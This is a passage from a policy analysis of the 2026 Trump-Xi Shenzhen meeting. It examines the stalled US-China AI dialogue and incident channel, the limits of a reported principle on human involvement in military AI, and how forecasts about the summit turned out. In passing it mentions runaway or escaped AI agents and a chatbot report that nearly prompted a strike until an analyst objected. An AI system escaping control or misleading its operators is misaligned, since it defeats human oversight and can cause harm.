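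The only known joint text from the day's talks was a "Declaration toward Peace", which Trump and Xi issued with the Russian president, Vladimir Putin. *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (Croucher, 2026) describes its clauses on reforming the United Nations, producing more fuel, protecting state officials from international courts and avoiding nuclear war. None of the clauses quoted there mentions AI. The declaration would have been an obvious place to repeat that humans must control the use of nuclear weapons, since the United States and China had both accepted this in 2024. Perhaps Russia objected, or nobody suggested it. The three countries promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, again without setting a date.

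### Whether the dialogue met and the channel opened

In September the two governments had scheduled the dialogue's next exchange for November. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), the Chinese state news agency's first report of the agreement, called it the "next round". No English-language report from before 6 December appears to describe such a round, so it is not known whether it took place or who attended. The foreign press could have missed a short notice in Chinese.

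The two governments may have counted the leaders' meeting as the November exchange. Bessent had said beforehand that Shenzhen would advance the dialogue, and both leaders talked about AI. But they had only an hour and also discussed trade, Taiwan and Iran, so they are unlikely to have discussed in any detail how to test a model or whom to call about a runaway agent. Alternatively, officials may have met separately without announcing it, or the round may have been delayed.

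China's disclosure of other talks makes an unannounced second round on AI less likely. The Board of Trade, set up by the two countries after the May summit, held its first meeting by video on 13 November. Ng reports that China's Commerce Ministry announced the meeting six days later and added that a working group on agriculture would meet soon. The same ministry had disclosed September's AI talks within four days, according to Global Times. If its negotiators had held a second round on AI in November, the ministry would probably have said so by early December.

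Some coverage made it seem that more was happening. Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported Bessent's 10 November speech as the launch of a new dialogue, but he was describing the one from September. EconoTimes still listed the talks as due a week later.

There is no public evidence that the incident channel was working either. Brookings advertised its 23 November discussion as about how the two countries "are moving forward" with the dialogue and the channel, which suggests unfinished work. Governments could have opened the channel without announcing it, and technicians could have been exchanging test messages in private. But a channel known only to governments would be of limited use, because a developer whose agent has escaped needs to know which office to tell.

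Bessent's interview on 20 November, a day after the meeting, supports the same conclusion. He listed the trip's achievements, but the Reuters account carried by AsiaOne contains nothing about the channel he had promoted ten days earlier. He did bring up "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using, the kind of criminal misuse he had wanted to discuss with Beijing since May. The dialogue would be a natural place to raise it, but the remedy he offered was for American laboratories to keep their lead.

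| Subject | What Shenzhen added | Public position on 6 December |
|---|---|---|
| Regular dialogue | Xi's general call for more communication on AI risks | No report of a November round, and no date for another |
| AI incident response | Nothing | A channel agreed in September, with no sign that it is working |
| Information exchange | Nothing | No published agenda |
| Incident framework as a whole | Nothing | No published text |
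| Military AI (outside the framework) | An agreement on human involvement, according to Bessent | No published text |

### What Bessent said about military AI

Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", using the administration's name for AI. He added that SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", and later said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". AsiaOne's report also refers to "other safeguards" but does not name any.

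The closest precedent is Biden and Xi's statement in Lima in November 2024. The White House included it in its account of their meeting, and China included the same point in its summary.

| | Biden and Xi, November 2024 | Bessent, 20 November 2026 | Chinese readout, 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form | Written accounts from both governments | Spoken remarks by one American official | Written account from one government |
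| Who takes the position | Both leaders | Both leaders, according to Bessent | Xi |
| Role for people | "human control" | "involved" | "human control" |
| What it applies to | "the decision to use nuclear weapons" | "any military decisions", then "major military actions" | AI in general |
| Strength | The leaders "affirmed the need to maintain" control | AI "should not be allowed" to act alone | The two countries should "ensure" control |

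The 2024 wording is narrow but fairly clear. It covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, which very few people in either country can make, and "maintain" implies that both governments already had human control over that decision. The Lima statement also called for prudence and responsibility in developing military AI, but it did not specify what part people should play in decisions that did not involve nuclear weapons.

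Bessent's version would extend the principle to conventional war, a considerable step. It is also looser, because a person can be involved in a decision without controlling it, for example by typing in coordinates that a computer has chosen. His first phrase covers every military decision, but the other two cover only "major" ones, and he did not explain what makes an action major. The third applies only to launching an operation, so a swarm of drones that a person had launched could then choose its own targets.

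The Chinese readout is compatible with all this but does not confirm it. Xi's statement that AI must "always" remain under human control covers military AI by implication, but he did not single out the armed forces, and the readout does not record that Trump agreed with him.

The Biden administration and Beijing took more than a year to agree on the single sentence about nuclear weapons, so Trump and Xi are unlikely to have settled a much wider rule in part of an hour unless officials had prepared it. Some preparation is possible, because Bessent had put human judgment on the agenda in his speech of 10 November. His words on television, "when it says that both sides agree", also sound as if he were referring to a document, but he may have been speaking loosely. Most likely, Xi made his usual point about human control, Trump agreed, and Bessent described the exchange in military terms. More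 than a week later, neither side had explained how the understanding would work in practice, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

### Deciding, approving and stopping

What the understanding would require depends on what the human has to do. Suppose 40 drones are flying towards a warship and will reach it in 60 seconds. The ship has an AI system that can track them and fire at them, and one officer is on duty:

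| The officer's role | Who picks the targets | If the officer does nothing | What the officer can do in 60 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding | The officer, using the system's information | The ship does not fire | Choose a few targets at most |
| Approving | The system, which asks before each shot | The ship does not fire | Spend 1.5 seconds on each request |
| Being able to stop | The system | The ship fires | Watch, and call off the attack if something looks wrong |

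An officer who decides has to assess the target, while one who approves only has to accept or reject the system's assessment, and in 1.5 seconds will probably accept it. The power to stop an attack is the weakest safeguard against a system that fires by mistake, because the attack goes ahead if the officer is distracted or does not understand what is happening. It is also the only one of the three that leaves the ship a good chance against 40 drones, so armed forces are reluctant to give it up.

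All three arrangements "involve" a human. Bessent's rule against autonomous action might exclude the last one, since the system acts without asking, but an official could reply that a supervised system is not autonomous. The 2024 phrase, "human control over the decision", is harder to reconcile with an arrangement in which a human can only stop the system, because a missile could be launched without any human deciding to launch it if nobody intervened in time.

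The two governments' policies leave room for such disagreements. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but it does not ban weapons that select targets themselves. In a 2018 paper for United Nations talks, China listed the defining features of a lethal autonomous weapon, one of which is that nobody can stop it once it has started. A weapon with an off switch would fall outside that definition. Both governments could therefore endorse Bessent's sentence and carry on with the weapons they were already developing.

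The two sides would also find it very hard to check on each other, because a drone's wreckage does not show whether a person approved the strike, and neither military will hand over its command records.

Even full compliance would not have prevented the near miss over the Chinese cargo ship, because people were involved in that operation from the start. The operation ended only because an analyst was senior enough to object to the chatbot's report. A useful rule would have to cover what the people involved can see, how long they have to check it and whether they can refuse.

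The principle could also discourage reports through the incident channel. A government that has promised to keep humans in charge will find it more embarrassing to report that one of its systems attacked something by itself, because the report would admit a broken promise as well as an accident. The two governments could avoid this by agreeing not to treat a promptly reported malfunction as a violation. Without such an agreement, commanders might prefer to claim that a person had ordered the strike, which would be more dangerous for the other side to believe than a malfunction.

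### How the predictions turned out

Few people who made predictions before the summit gave dates or probabilities, so the scores below are rough. They are based on what was public by 6 December, and a later announcement about the channel would change some of them.

| Who | Expectation | What happened | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matt Sheehan and Kyle Chan | A structured, continuing dialogue and a way to communicate about fast-moving incidents, which they hoped for more than they forecast | No published schedule, and no sign of a working channel | Not met |
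| James Andrew Lewis | Principles and guidelines are more realistic than arms control | A loose principle on military AI | Right, if Bessent's account is accurate |
| The *South China Morning Post*'s sources | The incident framework as a "potential deliverable" | The leaders did not announce it | Not met, though "potential" promised little |
| Bessent | Progress on the dialogue, including testing and human control | Something on human control, nothing on testing | Partly right |
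| Observers in The Business Times | No big changes | No big changes | Right |
| American officials | A focus on the existing trade agreement | Trade was prominent, but so were AI, Iran and Taiwan | Mostly right |
| A risk analyst quoted by CNBC | Room for an AI security hotline | The leaders did not announce one | Not met |
| David Sacks of the Council on Foreign Relations | A symbolic success for Xi | Xi hosted both Trump and Putin | Right, but hard to get wrong |
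| Alfredo Montufar-Helu | No negotiation over looser chip controls (said in September) | Washington tightened them three days before the meeting | Right |

The cautious forecasts were the most accurate, partly because they were hard to prove wrong. On the day of the meeting, analysts quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin end historic summit* (2026) still thought the talks were unlikely to change the big disputes, including the one over AI.

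By 6 December the two governments had an agreement to talk, as they had in September, but no working channel and no limit on AI development. The second round of talks was overdue. Sceptics had correctly predicted that the two countries would not accept limits, but neither government is known to have proposed any, so Shenzhen was hardly a test of that prediction. Their warning that nobody would answer the line remains untested.

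None of the forecasts in the table mentioned a principle on military AI. Sun Chenghao came closest, proposing that experts discuss a wider rule before either government took a position. If Bessent is right, the leaders took a position first, and officials and experts now have to work out what it means.

### What was left for Miami

Trump and Xi were due to meet for the fourth time in 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. According to AsiaOne, two trade matters remained for that meeting: completing the tariff cuts on about $30 billion of each country's goods, and deciding what happens to the tariff truce, which runs out on 10 January 2027. BigGo Finance reported that the leaders had already agreed in Shenzhen to extend the truce, but Bessent gave no such detail, and Reuters treated its future as open.

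Bessent said he was approaching Miami with "a very realistic point of view". In the remarks Reuters reported, he did not mention any plans for AI there. The action plan on "strategic stability" that Beijing announced could include AI, but the Chinese readout does not give its contents or a deadline.

The easiest thing for the leaders to announce in Miami would be a date for the dialogue's next round and the names of the officials who will lead it. Naming an office in each capital to receive alerts would be more useful, and the two governments could do that before agreeing on a notification threshold. The military understanding needs a text that both sides publish, even if it is only one sentence, because Beijing cannot be held to an American official's paraphrase.

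The United States is hosting this time, so the White House has more say over the programme and more reason to want results. But the same small group of officials also has to settle the tariffs, and after Miami they will have less than four weeks before the truce expires.
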